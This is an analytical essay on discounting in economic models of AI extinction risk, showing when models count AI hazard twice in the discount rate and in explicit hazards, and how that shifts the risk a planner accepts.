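Mintz-Woo answers the complaint about meaning by comparing future wellbeing to a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. The bet is worth £5 today, although it never pays £5, and a winner's £10 is still worth £10. Similarly, a planner can discount a future person's wellbeing today without thinking it will be worth less when it arrives. This seems a good answer, but it does not help with the more serious complaint. Mintz-Woo responds to that one mostly by limiting his claim to probabilities that change roughly exponentially, and he allows that discounting could in principle take other forms.

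A constant discount rate may well be the wrong way to represent AI risk. Suppose the AI hazard is 0.35% a year for thirty years and then disappears, for a total risk of 10%, and the background hazard is 0.08% a year. With constant wellbeing and no impatience, the future is worth about 1,130 years of present wellbeing. A planner who adds the 0.35% to a constant discount rate gets only 233 years, because the rate still includes the AI hazard after it has disappeared.

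The philosopher John Broome, whose objections Mintz-Woo also discusses, proposes that planners list the possible futures, assign each a probability and a value, and take the weighted average. Readers could then see which risks the planner had included, and the planner could treat every risk the same way. Mintz-Woo replies that modellers can remember what their discount rate represents, as they already do when they discount for rising incomes. That is hard for someone who takes the rate from another author's paper. Mintz-Woo's better reply is that Broome's method requires a value for extinction, while discounting does not.

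Broome also objects that discounting makes the badness of an event depend on when people judge it. People who lived before Caesar would have discounted the World Wars so heavily that Caesar's wars seemed worse. We judge the World Wars to be worse, and those earlier people could have foreseen that we would. Mintz-Woo replies that the future was uncertain to them, whereas we know what happened.

An example from Greaves helps show why this reply works for risk but not for impatience. Ben discounts later pleasures by 60% a day, so on Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he considers both days equally important and regrets his choice, although he has learned nothing new. Suppose instead that Ben is perfectly patient but has a 60% chance of dying each night. He makes the same choice on Monday. If he wakes up on Wednesday, he will wish he had waited, but he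 has learned that he survived, and his choice was reasonable given what he knew on Monday. Broome's objection is therefore strong against i and very weak against h, even though both enter the formula in the same way.

Parfit thought that planners who combine their different reasons for discounting into one social discount rate make themselves "morally blind". His list of reasons included probability, rising incomes and special duties to one's children.

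### AI extinction in a model of AI policy

In a climate model, extinction caused by AI meets Mintz-Woo's conditions about as well as an asteroid strike does, so a planner choosing emissions targets may include h_A in the discount rate. In a model that compares AI policies, the risk is not exogenous, because its probability depends on the policy the planner chooses. Mintz-Woo notes in passing that the events a planner may discount for depend on the model and the policies being evaluated.

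The correct rate for discounting wellbeing is i + h_B if the planner does without AI and i + h_B + h_A if the planner adopts it. No single value of ρ is correct for both cases, so the model has to represent the AI hazard separately. The value of extinction, x, also no longer cancels when the two policies are compared, because their survival probabilities differ and the difference between the policies in year t includes the term (S_B(t) − S_A(t))·x. This is why the AI models have to set a value for extinction, usually zero, and why the constant ū matters so much in them.

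Some AI risk can still be independent of the policy in the model. A small country deciding whether to license AI systems may have no influence over the danger from systems that other countries build. Its planner may include that danger in ρ along with the risk from asteroids, as long as the model separately adds only the risk from the country's own systems.

### A definition of double counting

A model counts the risk of extinction from AI twice only if all of the following are true:

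1. Its utility discount rate contains an extinction hazard.
2. That hazard includes extinction from AI.
3. The model adds the same AI risk again, as a yearly hazard or as a one-off risk.

A model with ρ = 2% does not double-count extinction risk if the whole 2% is impatience. A model with ρ = 0.1% also avoids double counting if the 0.1% is the extinction risk from everything except AI. A climate model can include extinction risk from AI in its discount rate without counting it twice, because AI appears nowhere else in the model.

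Double counting overstates the hazard by the amount of AI hazard already in ρ, which can be much smaller than the hazard the model adds explicitly. If ρ includes 0.05% for AI and the model adds a further 1%, only the 0.05% is counted twice. If a paper doesn't explain what its ρ includes, the number is ambiguous, and a reader cannot tell whether the paper counts AI hazard twice.

The effect of double counting is easy to calculate when wellbeing is constant. A constant flow of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 1/r years of present wellbeing when discounted at a rate r. If we leave out the background hazard, the correct value of the future with AI is 1/(i + h_A), and a planner who counts the AI hazard twice gets 1/(i + 2h_A). The table uses an AI hazard of 0.1% a year.

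| Impatience, i | Value counted once (years) | Value counted twice (years) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 333 | 33% |
| 1% | 90.9 | 83.3 | 8% |
| 2% | 47.6 | 45.5 | 5% |

The share lost is h_A/(i + 2h_A), which is never more than half. It is small for an impatient planner, who cares little about the distant years in which the extra discounting builds up. It is largest for planners who follow Stern in rejecting impatience.

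If wellbeing grows without limit, the loss can be larger than half. With γ = 1, a year of life worth six years of consumption today, and consumption growth of 2% a year, yearly wellbeing is 6 + 0.02t and its discounted total is 6/ρ + 0.02/ρ². If there is no impatience, counting a 0.1% hazard twice raises ρ from 0.1% to 0.2% and cuts this total from 26,000 to 8,000, a loss of 69%.

If the AI hazard is temporary, counting it twice lowers the value of the future less than treating it as permanent does. In the example of a hazard that lasts thirty years, including it in a permanent discount rate lowers the value from about 1,130 years to 233. Counting it again explicitly for those thirty years lowers the value further, to 211.

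### Errors that resemble double counting

Several other treatments of AI risk look similar on paper. Suppose impatience is 1% and the background hazard is 0.1%. The AI hazard is 0.2% if developers are hasty and 0.1% if they are careful. The table gives the total rate at which the planner would discount wellbeing in each future.

| Treatment of the risk | No AI | Careful AI | Hasty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
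| Correct | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| AI risk counted twice | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| AI risk only in ρ | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| AI risk charged to the future without AI | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| All other risks dropped | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

When a planner counts the 0.2% risk from hasty developers twice, the discount rate for every future is 0.2 percentage points too high, but the differences between the rates remain correct. The planner makes the same choices as one who counts the risk once and has an impatience of 1.2% instead of 1%, so counting the risk twice does not make the planner twice as afraid of it.

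If AI risk appears only in ρ, the model applies the same discount rate whether AI is developed carefully or hastily. The planner would then spend nothing on reducing the risk, however dangerous AI was, because a lower risk would not change the calculation. Mintz-Woo makes the general point that a change in the discount rate affects all policies alike, so it cannot represent an event that affects them differently. A modeller trying to avoid double counting could make this error by deleting the explicit AI hazard and leaving ρ unchanged.

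A modeller can also mistakenly include AI risk in the future without AI, for example by using Ord's 1 in 6 as the risk humanity faces if it never builds AI. Ord's figure assumes that AI development goes ahead, and more than half of that risk comes from AI. This mistake makes building AI carefully look safer than never building it. Double counting includes the same mistake, since the discount rate ρ applies to every future, but a modeller can also make it without double counting.

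A model that drops every risk except AI treats the future without AI as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observed that this simplification is common. If the model still discounts for impatience, it modestly overvalues the long run. Without that discounting, the future without AI has infinite value if wellbeing never falls, and no finite gain could justify giving it up. A modeller who removed the whole extinction component from ρ to take out AI risk would make this error.

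Adding two different hazards is correct, even if they are the same size. A repeated figure in a model is a reason to check what each instance represents, but it is not by itself evidence of an error.

### Hard cases

Some dangers involve AI but are not clearly AI risks. For these, it helps to ask how likely extinction would be under each policy rather than how to classify the danger.

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. Ord's estimates have separate entries for AI and for engineered pandemics, and the pandemic entry, 1 in 30 for the century, comes to 0.034% a year. If a modeller puts this into ρ and also uses an AI hazard that covers misuse by terrorists, the model counts AI-designed viruses twice. To avoid this, the modeller has to estimate what the pandemic risk would be without AI. If it would be 0.02% a year, that part stays in ρ, and the other 0.014%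 belongs in h_A. A pandemic with survivors should not go into ρ because, as with Mintz-Woo's plague, its harm depends on the state of the world when it strikes, including any medicine that AI has provided by then.

AI might also lower a risk that it does not cause. Suppose that it halves the annual hazard of extinction from nuclear war, from 0.02% to 0.01%, by preventing false alarms. The hazard then depends on AI policy, so it is not exogenous. A modeller who leaves 0.02% in ρ for both futures counts nothing twice but misses a benefit of AI. The simplest remedy is to keep in ρ the 0.01% that remains under either policy and add the other 0.01% to the hazard in the future without AI. Any other division that gives each future the right total works equally well, such as keeping 0.02% in ρ and subtracting 0.01% in the future with AI.

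A takeover that humans survive differs from extinction because the survivors' wellbeing still counts. Take a planner with no impatience, a background hazard of 0.1% a year and an equal hazard of an AI takeover, after which life is half as good as before. The future is worth 750 years of present wellbeing, with 500 from before any takeover and 250 from after it. A planner who treats the takeover as extinction would value the future at only 500 years. But if life after the takeover were as bad as present life is good, the true value would be zero, and treating the takeover as extinction would overstate it by 500 years.

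AI takeovers can also enter a model twice. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, so his AI estimate may already cover some takeovers that people survive. A modeller who puts Ord's total risk estimate into ρ and also represents such takeovers as a loss of wellbeing has counted part of that danger twice, even if the model does not represent extinction from AI separately.

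## How published AI models treat the two rates

AI growth models usually represent the risk of extinction from AI explicitly, since they are meant to weigh that risk. They count it twice if ρ already includes it, but authors rarely say much about what their ρ includes. The evidence is often a phrase beside an equation, a footnote, or how an author varies ρ to test a result.

### Discount rates without extinction risk

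*The A.I. Dilemma* contains two models, and in the simpler one ρ has no effect on the decision. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and carries an AI hazard h_A. To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected utility for a population of N is

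exp(−h_A·T) · N·u(c₀·exp(gT)) / ρ

where c₀ is consumption at the start. Doubling ρ halves this total for every T, so the best T stays the same. Even if Jones had put the whole AI hazard into ρ by mistake, the planner would run the AI for the same number of years.

In the richer model, growth takes time and AI brings a one-off risk at the moment of adoption. Jones discounts at ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. He sets ρ − b, which he calls an "effective rate of time preference", at 1% and m at 1%, for a total of 2%. He does not give b a separate value, but ρ would be 2% if births replaced deaths (b = 1%) and 3% if the population grew by 1% a year (b = 2%). Jones's 1% is therefore not comparable with Stern's 0.1%, because Jones's figure is for ρ − b and Stern's was for ρ itself.

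Neither half of the 2% looks like an extinction hazard. One half is a death rate of 1%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years and covers people who die while others survive. Jones gives no extinction rationale for the other 1% and treats it as a measure of how much the planner cares about the future. To represent a longtermist, someone who puts great weight on distant generations, he lowers ρ − b to −0.45%. This figure is negative because births are subtracted; with b at 1%, ρ would be 0.55%. He also considers what happens as the total rate falls to zero and an infinite future is at stake. A rate that included a constant risk from asteroids or pandemics could not fall to zero just because the planner became more patient.

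Jones's ρ is best read as impatience alone, so he does not count AI risk twice. But his model omits any risk of extinction if humanity does without AI.

Jones lets the total discount rate depend on AI policy in one respect. In some scenarios AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, so he discounts the future with AI at 1.5% and the future without it at 2%. If AI posed a continuing extinction hazard, the future with that hazard would likewise need a higher discount rate.

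### Discount rates that cover other causes of extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more explicit. In their December 2024 draft, the planner maximises

∫₀^∞ exp(−ρt)·S(t)·u(C(t)) dt

where C(t) is consumption, and they define ρ as pure time preference "and/or some rate of natural and unavoidable existential risk". The survival probability S(t) covers only catastrophes that people cause. Their ρ may therefore contain an extinction hazard, but not one from AI, which is not a natural risk. The word "unavoidable" does not let AI in either. In their model, the hazard from technology falls towards zero as the planner gives up more consumption, so none of it is unavoidable.

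They also assume that better technology does not reduce natural risks. This keeps the natural hazard the same under every policy, which is necessary for it to stay in a discount rate. They acknowledge that technology might reduce these risks, and note that allowing for this would strengthen their case for growth.

Natural extinction risk makes up very little of ρ. The paper sets ρ at 2%, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, or about 0.0001%. Natural extinction can therefore account for at most about one part in 17,000 of ρ. Nearly all the rest is impatience, unless the savers and investors behind the macroeconomic estimates were also discounting for extinction. If the population is growing, the 2% is what remains after subtracting that growth, so with growth of 1% a year,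 impatience and natural risk together would be 3%.

Stern's 0.1% appears in this model too, but as a hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose its parameters so that the hazard from human technology is about 0.1% today, 75 years later. The calculation multiplies a scale factor of 0.00012 by the initial level of technology, 2, and by 75 years of growth at 2%:

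0.00012 × 2 × exp(0.02 × 75) ≈ 0.108%

Moving Stern's number from the discount rate to the hazard is legitimate because he meant it as an extinction hazard. But it doesn't exactly match Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard. It includes natural causes, which they assign to ρ, and excludes climate change, which belongs in their hazard because people cause it. The overlap in natural causes is a double count, but by the estimate they cite it is at most 0.0001 percentage points, and it is unrelated to AI.

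A reader who adapted the model could easily create a larger double count. A reader who shared Stern's objection to impatience might replace the 2% with his 0.1% and leave the rest unchanged. Stern's figure would then be in both the discount rate and the hazard, and the planner would discount for the same dangers twice. Adding a separate AI hazard would cause a similar problem, because the hazard from technology already covers AI, along with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

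In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now look for the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk of catastrophe, and they argue that this rate is typically positive and may be high. The total adds up hazards without discounting them, so ρ affects it only through the safety policy that a planner chooses. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a line from this version in which they call it "uncontroversial to discount later periods for reasons of uncertainty". The line fits the 2024 definition of ρ, but they do not specify which uncertainties they mean. The conclusion that they keep the risks separate therefore applies to the 2024 draft.

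Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* separates AI risk from other existential risks most plainly. It explains Jones's work to non-economists and then extends it. Houlden notes that the discount rate in Jones's simpler model could also stand for "annual existential risk that comes from sources other than AI", and uses 1% a year as an illustration. In the extension, the economy grows at 2% a year while the AI is off, and the AI hazard builds up over the years the AI runs, so ρ no longer cancels. The main examples also use 1% a year for the AI hazard, but the two figures represent different dangers and the planner should apply both.

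Houlden's values for ρ are harder to defend than the definition. Houlden suggests less than 1% for longtermists and 2% to 4% otherwise, which is roughly in line with the official American and British rates of 2% and 3.5%. If a rate of 2% consisted entirely of extinction risk from other causes, humanity would have an 86% chance of going extinct within a century. The official rates are also for discounting consumption, whereas the model needs a rate for wellbeing. The British 3.5% includes two percentage points for rising incomes, which the model's utility function already takes into account. Applying the full 3.5% to wellbeing would therefore count economic growth twice, and would make a steady future worth 29 years of present wellbeing instead of 67 years at 1.5%.

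Using a rate of 1.5% would fix that mistake, but it would also include the Treasury's allowance for catastrophe, and nobody could tell whether any of that allowance was for AI risk.

The post also describes a version of Jones's richer model with two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and another that the planner applies to later generations. AI extinction is still a one-off risk in that version, but a reader has to check whether either rate already includes it.

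Whether ρ represents impatience or risk also affects the accuracy of a published extinction risk. Houlden uses the model to study a pause, during which safety research lowers the AI hazard. Suppose the pause lasts five years and ρ is 1% a year. If ρ is the risk of extinction from other causes, humanity has a 4.9% chance of going extinct before the AI is switched on. If ρ is impatience, humanity survives the pause and the planner merely dislikes waiting. The planner would choose the same pause in both cases, but in the first case a published extinction risk that included only AI would be too low.

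Houlden's reading works only if AI leaves the other risks unchanged. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers superintelligent systems that could also protect people from nuclear weapons, bioweapons and hostile AI systems. Deploying such a system changes the background hazard, so a single ρ cannot represent that hazard both before and after deployment. "Other than AI" is also only a rough guide to the background hazard, because some AI risk, such as the threat from hostile AI systems, may exist whether or not the planner deploys the new system.

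### A discount rate that may include fear of extinction

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* is the hardest model to classify. Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with futures in which AI takes over and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. After a takeover, extinction may follow immediately with some probability, at a known later date, or through a hazard that rises with consumption. Their general formula weights wellbeing at time t by exp(−ρt)·M(t), where M(t) is the survival probability, so the risk from AI enters through M(t), outside ρ.

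The doubt comes from a footnote in which Growiec and Prettner write that ρ may reflect several motives for impatience, including short-sightedness and "the fear of individual death or human extinction". They do not specify what people fear will cause the extinction. If the feared cause is AI, ρ includes some of the danger that M(t) also represents.

In their companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner call extinction risk "an indispensable component of the discount rate" and name AI among the developments that could increase it. They leave out impatience, so with a constant population the planner's long-run discount rate is the extinction hazard. A modeller who believed AI was the main threat, took ρ from this paper and then multiplied by M(t) would count the AI hazard twice.

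The two papers are consistent if the discount rate in the companion paper corresponds to ρ plus the hazard in the AI model. There is some evidence that Growiec and Prettner intend this. They call exp(−ρt)·M(t) the "extinction-adjusted discount factor", which would be an odd name if ρ already included the adjustment. The footnote also describes why people might be impatient, not how Growiec and Prettner chose their values for ρ. They did not build ρ out of separate parts, but ran the model with rates of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% and reported the results for each.

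The amount of double counting could vary widely across these rates. Ord's estimate of the AI hazard, 0.105% a year, would make up more than half of the lowest rate but only about 2% of the highest. There is no double counting if every rate in the grid is read as impatience, or as impatience plus risks unrelated to AI. The model is ambiguous because the paper allows both this reading and one in which ρ includes fear of AI.

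Growiec and Prettner also consider a society that gives extinction more weight than its probability justifies. They write that the extra weight would "simply add to the discount rate", which is correct for the future with AI if the hazard is constant. Suppose society treats a hazard of 0.1% a year as if it were 0.2%. It then discounts that future at ρ + 0.2%, the same as if ρ were 0.1 percentage points higher and M(t) were unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as in a double count, but here the extra weight reflects a preference that society may have.

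The shortcut fails for the comparison they make, because they use the same ρ for the future without a takeover. That future has no AI hazard, so a higher ρ penalises it for a danger it avoids. The shortcut also fails for immediate extinction. A society that doubled the weight on extinction would treat a 1% chance as a 2% chance, and changing ρ cannot do this. Raising ρ may even have the opposite of the effect such a society wants. In their calculations, a planner with a higher ρ tolerates an earlier date of certain extinction, so adding fear of extinction to ρ would make the planner more willing to accept extinction.

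Growiec and Prettner leave asteroids and other background risks out of their model. They argue in another footnote that a small, constant background hazard would not change their results qualitatively, as long as ρ is positive. This seems right, because a hazard that is the same in both futures acts like a slightly higher ρ, and their grid covers a wide range of ρ values. The numbers could still change noticeably for a patient planner. A background hazard of 0.08% a year, close to Ord's estimate, lowers the value of a steady future by 29% if ρ is 0.2% but by less than 3% if ρ is 3%.

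The paradox in the companion paper's title also depends on which risks belong in the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who learn of a greater extinction risk become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk, but this exception is very large because it includes any safety measure people expect to work. The argument is more convincing for investments such as railways or schools, which lose expected value when the chance of extinction rises and do nothing to reduce it.

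### Calculations in which ρ matters little

Some calculations about AI risk don't need a utility discount rate. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. If the danger extends over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person per year, and he concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile if the spending is effective enough.

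Discounting affects this calculation only through the $10 million, which reflects how much people value their later years. If they already saw a 1% chance that AI would kill them, they would value those years less, but by at most 1%, so the $100,000 would be too low by at most about $1,000.

Jones also finds that in most of his scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce extinction risk, even if future generations counted for nothing. Ignoring future generations leaves out the distant future, where double counting causes the largest errors. Counting a hazard of 0.1% a year twice lowers the value of the 40 years a middle-aged person might have left by only about 2%.

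A more recent model, from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), avoids double counting by keeping risk and benefit separate instead of combining them into one total. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. A regulator limits both the delay to new models and the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One policy in the model lowers the risk to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of AI services by 13%.

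Gan deliberately does not convert the 8% and the 13% into a common unit. The risk follows directly from the accumulated hazard, so the choice of ρ does not affect it. Combining the figures would require a value for the future after those five years and a utility discount rate that excludes the AI risk. The double count would still be small compared with the risk itself. A 75% chance over 18 months is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 92% a year, more than 900 times Stern's 0.1%.

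Gan's model has two AI hazards. One accumulates with each month that people operate a model of a given capability, and the other with each step towards a more capable model. Policy affects them differently. A company that slows down takes the same steps over a longer period, so it faces more of the monthly hazard but the same total hazard from the steps. Adding the two hazards does not double count risk as long as the modeller does not estimate each from a forecast that already includes both.

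Some models of risky AI do not include extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast society should adopt a technology whose dangers it is still learning about. According to Jones, they show that delay can be optimal if some of the costs are hard to reverse. People survive to bear those costs, so even if the discount rate in such a model includes extinction risk, the model does not add that risk a second time.

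A model can also double count the risk of individual death. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Its models include both a probability of catastrophe and a discount rate. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that a person who no longer aged would live for about 1,400 years, based on the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds. That lifespan is equivalent to a death rate of about 0.07% a year. In such a model, a discount rate on future years of life should not also include the ordinary chance of dying, because the assumed lifespan already accounts for it.

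### Verdicts

None of these models clearly counts extinction risk from AI twice, and nobody seems to have claimed in print that any named AI model does.

In the table, "separate" means that ρ does not appear to include the AI risk that the model represents elsewhere.

| Model | Meaning of ρ | Value | Where AI risk enters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2023, simpler model | Discount rate, with no further explanation | Cancels out | Yearly hazard, all taken at once | Separate |
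| Jones, 2023, richer model | Time preference | 1% after subtracting births, plus 1% for deaths | One-off risk | Separate |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 draft | Time preference, natural extinction risk, or both | 2% | Yearly hazard from all human technology | Separate |
| Houlden | Discount on welfare, or extinction risk from other sources | 2% to 4%, or below 1% for longtermists | Yearly hazard while AI runs | Separate |
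| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | Impatience, which may reflect fear of extinction | 0.2% to 5% | One-off risk, known date or rising hazard | Ambiguous |
| Jones, 2025, opening calculation | No explicit ρ | None | 1% risk of death | Separate |
| Gan | Plays no part in the risk figures | None | Monthly hazard | Separate |

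## How separating the rates changes the risk a planner accepts

Taking double-counted AI risk out of ρ lowers the discount rate. The planner then accepts less risk from AI in some models, more in others, and exactly the same amount in one.

### A model in which ρ cancels

In the simpler model of Jones, where the planner chooses how long to run the AI, ρ cancels because it scales the cost and the benefit of another year equally. One more year of AI brings a chance h_A of losing every future year, each of which is worth v(c) years of consumption. In return, consumption is higher by a fraction g in every future year. The best time to stop is when consumption reaches the level c* at which

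v(c*) = g/h_A

Jones takes g = 10% and tries two values of h_A, with v starting at 6.

| γ | Years of AI if h_A = 1% | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of AI if h_A = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With h_A = 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. Raising h_A to 2% lowers the target to 5, which v has already passed, so the planner never switches the AI on. If γ = 1, that extra percentage point cuts the run from 40 years to none, whereas a mistake in ρ would not change any result in this table.

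ρ no longer cancels in Houlden's extension, where consumption keeps growing at g₀ = 2% a year without the AI. In one case, with γ just above 1, this shortens the best run from 37 years to 15. If γ is exactly 1, Houlden's assumptions lead to the condition

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/h_A − g₀/ρ

A planner with g = 10%, h_A = 1% and ρ = 2% now runs the AI for 10 years and accepts a 9.5% risk of extinction. Lowering ρ by 0.1 percentage points shortens the run to about 9.5 years and reduces the risk to 9.0%. At ρ = 1% the planner never switches the AI on. People would still get richer without AI, only more slowly, and a patient planner minds that delay less than the risk of extinction.

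### The cutoff for an AI that brings unlimited consumption

Jones's richer model gives a formula for the risk cutoff in an extreme case, where AI brings a one-off risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, unlimited consumption from the first day. The planner discounts future years at a total rate R, which is ρ − b + m in Jones's notation, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Any AI risk that a modeller wrongly includes in ρ raises R by the same amount.

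For γ above 1, unlimited consumption takes wellbeing straight to its ceiling, ū, and keeps it there, which is worth ū/R. Without AI, wellbeing starts below the ceiling, and ordinary growth closes the gap at a rate of (γ − 1)g₀ a year. Comparing the two futures gives

p* = [1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)] · [R/(R + (γ − 1)g₀)]

The first bracket is the share of the highest possible wellbeing that people lack today. With γ = 2 and v = 6, it is one seventh. The second bracket accounts for ordinary growth, which would eventually supply the same wellbeing without AI. It is close to 1 for a planner who cares only about the next few years and close to 0 for one who cares about the next ten thousand years.

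Jones did not calculate the effect of a double count, so the figures below are new calculations from his formula, with γ = 2, v = 6 and g₀ = 2%. The last two columns give the highest yearly AI hazard the planner would tolerate if the hazard continued forever instead of being a one-off risk.

| R with AI risk in it | R without it | One-off cutoff, with the error | One-off cutoff, corrected | Tolerated yearly hazard, with the error | Tolerated yearly hazard, corrected |
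|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 0.154% | 0.142% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.015% | 0.010% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.30% | 0.68% | 0.0026% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.68% | 0.14% | 0.0007% | 0.00003% |

At Jones's own rate of 2%, the error is too small to matter. In the third row, a planner without impatience uses Stern's background hazard of 0.1% and mistakenly adds another 0.1% for AI, which nearly doubles the cutoff. In the last row, four fifths of the total rate of 0.1% is really AI risk, and the planner accepts almost five times as much risk as it should.

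The error grows because R is far below g₀ in the lower rows, where the cutoff is nearly proportional to R. A permanent hazard makes this worse. The planner then discounts the future with AI at R + h_A, and the highest tolerable hazard is

h_A = R · p*/(1 − p*)

When R is small, p* is roughly proportional to R, so the hazard a planner tolerates is roughly proportional to R². Doubling R from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore almost quadruples that hazard. A patient planner tolerates very little permanent hazard, since even the uncorrected figure of 0.0026% a year is about a fortieth of Ord's estimate of the AI hazard.

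A wrong cutoff changes the decision only if the actual risk is between the wrong cutoff and the right one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates of extinction risk from AI were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. If we treat these as one-off risks, the error in the third row doesn't change the decision under either estimate, because 0.38% is below both cutoffs and 3% is above both. The error in the last row does change the decision of a planner who believes the superforecasters. That planner would refuse under the correct cutoff of 0.14% but go ahead under the padded cutoff of 0.68%.

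### Why patience sometimes raises the cutoff

In every case so far, taking AI risk out of ρ either left the planner's choice unchanged or made the planner more cautious. Growiec and Prettner find that for some values of γ it makes the planner less cautious. They calculate the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction for many combinations of ρ, γ and growth. These are their results when an AI takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

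| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.278% | 0.00127% |
| 3% | 45.4% | 0.280% | 0.00115% |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0.217% | 0.00071% |
| 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.080% | 0.00020% |

A lower ρ raises the tolerated extinction risk when γ = 1, but in the γ = 2 column the tolerated risk falls by five sixths as ρ goes from 5% to 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner's statement that "a more patient population would tolerate a higher immediate extinction risk" therefore does not hold in general. They reason that a lower ρ makes the wealth that AI brings later count for more, but it also raises the value of the future without AI, and the tolerated risk depends on the ratio of the two values.

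If γ = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling. The gap between wellbeing with AI and without it widens every year, so AI helps most in the distant future, and a planner who gives that future more weight has more to gain from the gamble. As ρ approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 1 − g₀/g, which is 94% with these growth rates. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches the same ceiling with or without AI. AI then adds almost nothing to wellbeing in the distant future, but the gamble still risks losing those years to extinction. As ρ approaches zero, the cutoff also approaches zero.

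The same logic applies to a double count. Suppose the lowest rate in the grid, 0.2%, includes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. Removing those points from the rate lowers the cutoff from 0.080% to 0.044% if γ = 1.5 but raises it from 88% to 91% if γ = 1. The double count therefore leads a planner to accept too much risk if γ = 1.5 and slightly too little if γ = 1.

In the γ = 1.5 column the tolerated risk rises slightly before it falls. Growth takes time, even at 30% a year, and a very impatient planner cares mostly about years in which AI has not yet made people much richer. The highest cutoff comes when ρ is about

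(γ − 1)·√(g₀·g)

which is 3.6% for γ = 1.5 and 7.2% for γ = 2. Above this rate, removing AI risk from ρ raises the cutoff even though utility has a ceiling. An AI that brings unlimited consumption at once has no such peak, because even the most impatient planner gets the benefit immediately.

Two misprints could mislead readers of these results. Growiec and Prettner give the cutoff for ρ = 3% and γ = 1.5 as 0.0028% in the text, but the correct figure is 0.28%, as in their table and discussion. The table also repeats the number for 10% growth in the entry for 5% growth, ρ = 1% and γ = 1.5, where their formula gives about 0.11%.

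### How much of the difference comes from the value of life

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of several per cent, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts about one in 100,000. Discounting explains very little of this difference. Growiec and Prettner's γ = 1 column implies that today's consumption in their model is about 47,000 times the level at which existence is no better than extinction, and the other two columns fit the same figure. They presumably entered consumption in dollars, which would make that level one dollar a year. In Jones's calibration, it is about $5,700 when γ = 2.

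The choice makes little difference if γ = 1, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption instead of Jones's 6. But it is worth about 430 years of consumption with γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 with γ = 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. If we keep γ = 1.5, ρ = 3% and the same growth rates but set v to Jones's value of 6, the cutoff is about 16% instead of 0.28%.

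After this correction, a more patient planner still accepts less risk. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% reduces the cutoff from 16% to 4.3%. These cutoffs are high enough to fall among the risks that experts discuss, so an error in ρ is more likely to change a decision than it would be with Growiec and Prettner's numbers.

### Extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes everybody rich and then certainly causes extinction at a known date. They look for the earliest extinction date the planner would still accept. The dates below assume 30% growth and are in years after the takeover.

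| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 118 |
| 3% | 42 | 196 |
| 1% | 85 | 613 |
| 0.2% | 267 | 3,567 |

For both values of γ, a patient planner accepts certain extinction only at a later date. With γ = 1, the planner who accepts an 88% risk of immediate extinction therefore refuses certain extinction in 250 years. If humanity survives the immediate risk, it keeps an endless and ever richer future. Certain extinction at a fixed date removes the later part of that future, which the patient planner values most.

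When utility has a ceiling, there is a simple link between the two tables. By the time extinction comes, people are so rich that wellbeing is practically at its maximum. Losing everything after date T then costs the same as an immediate extinction risk of exp(−ρT), so the earliest acceptable date is

T ≈ ln(1/p*)/ρ

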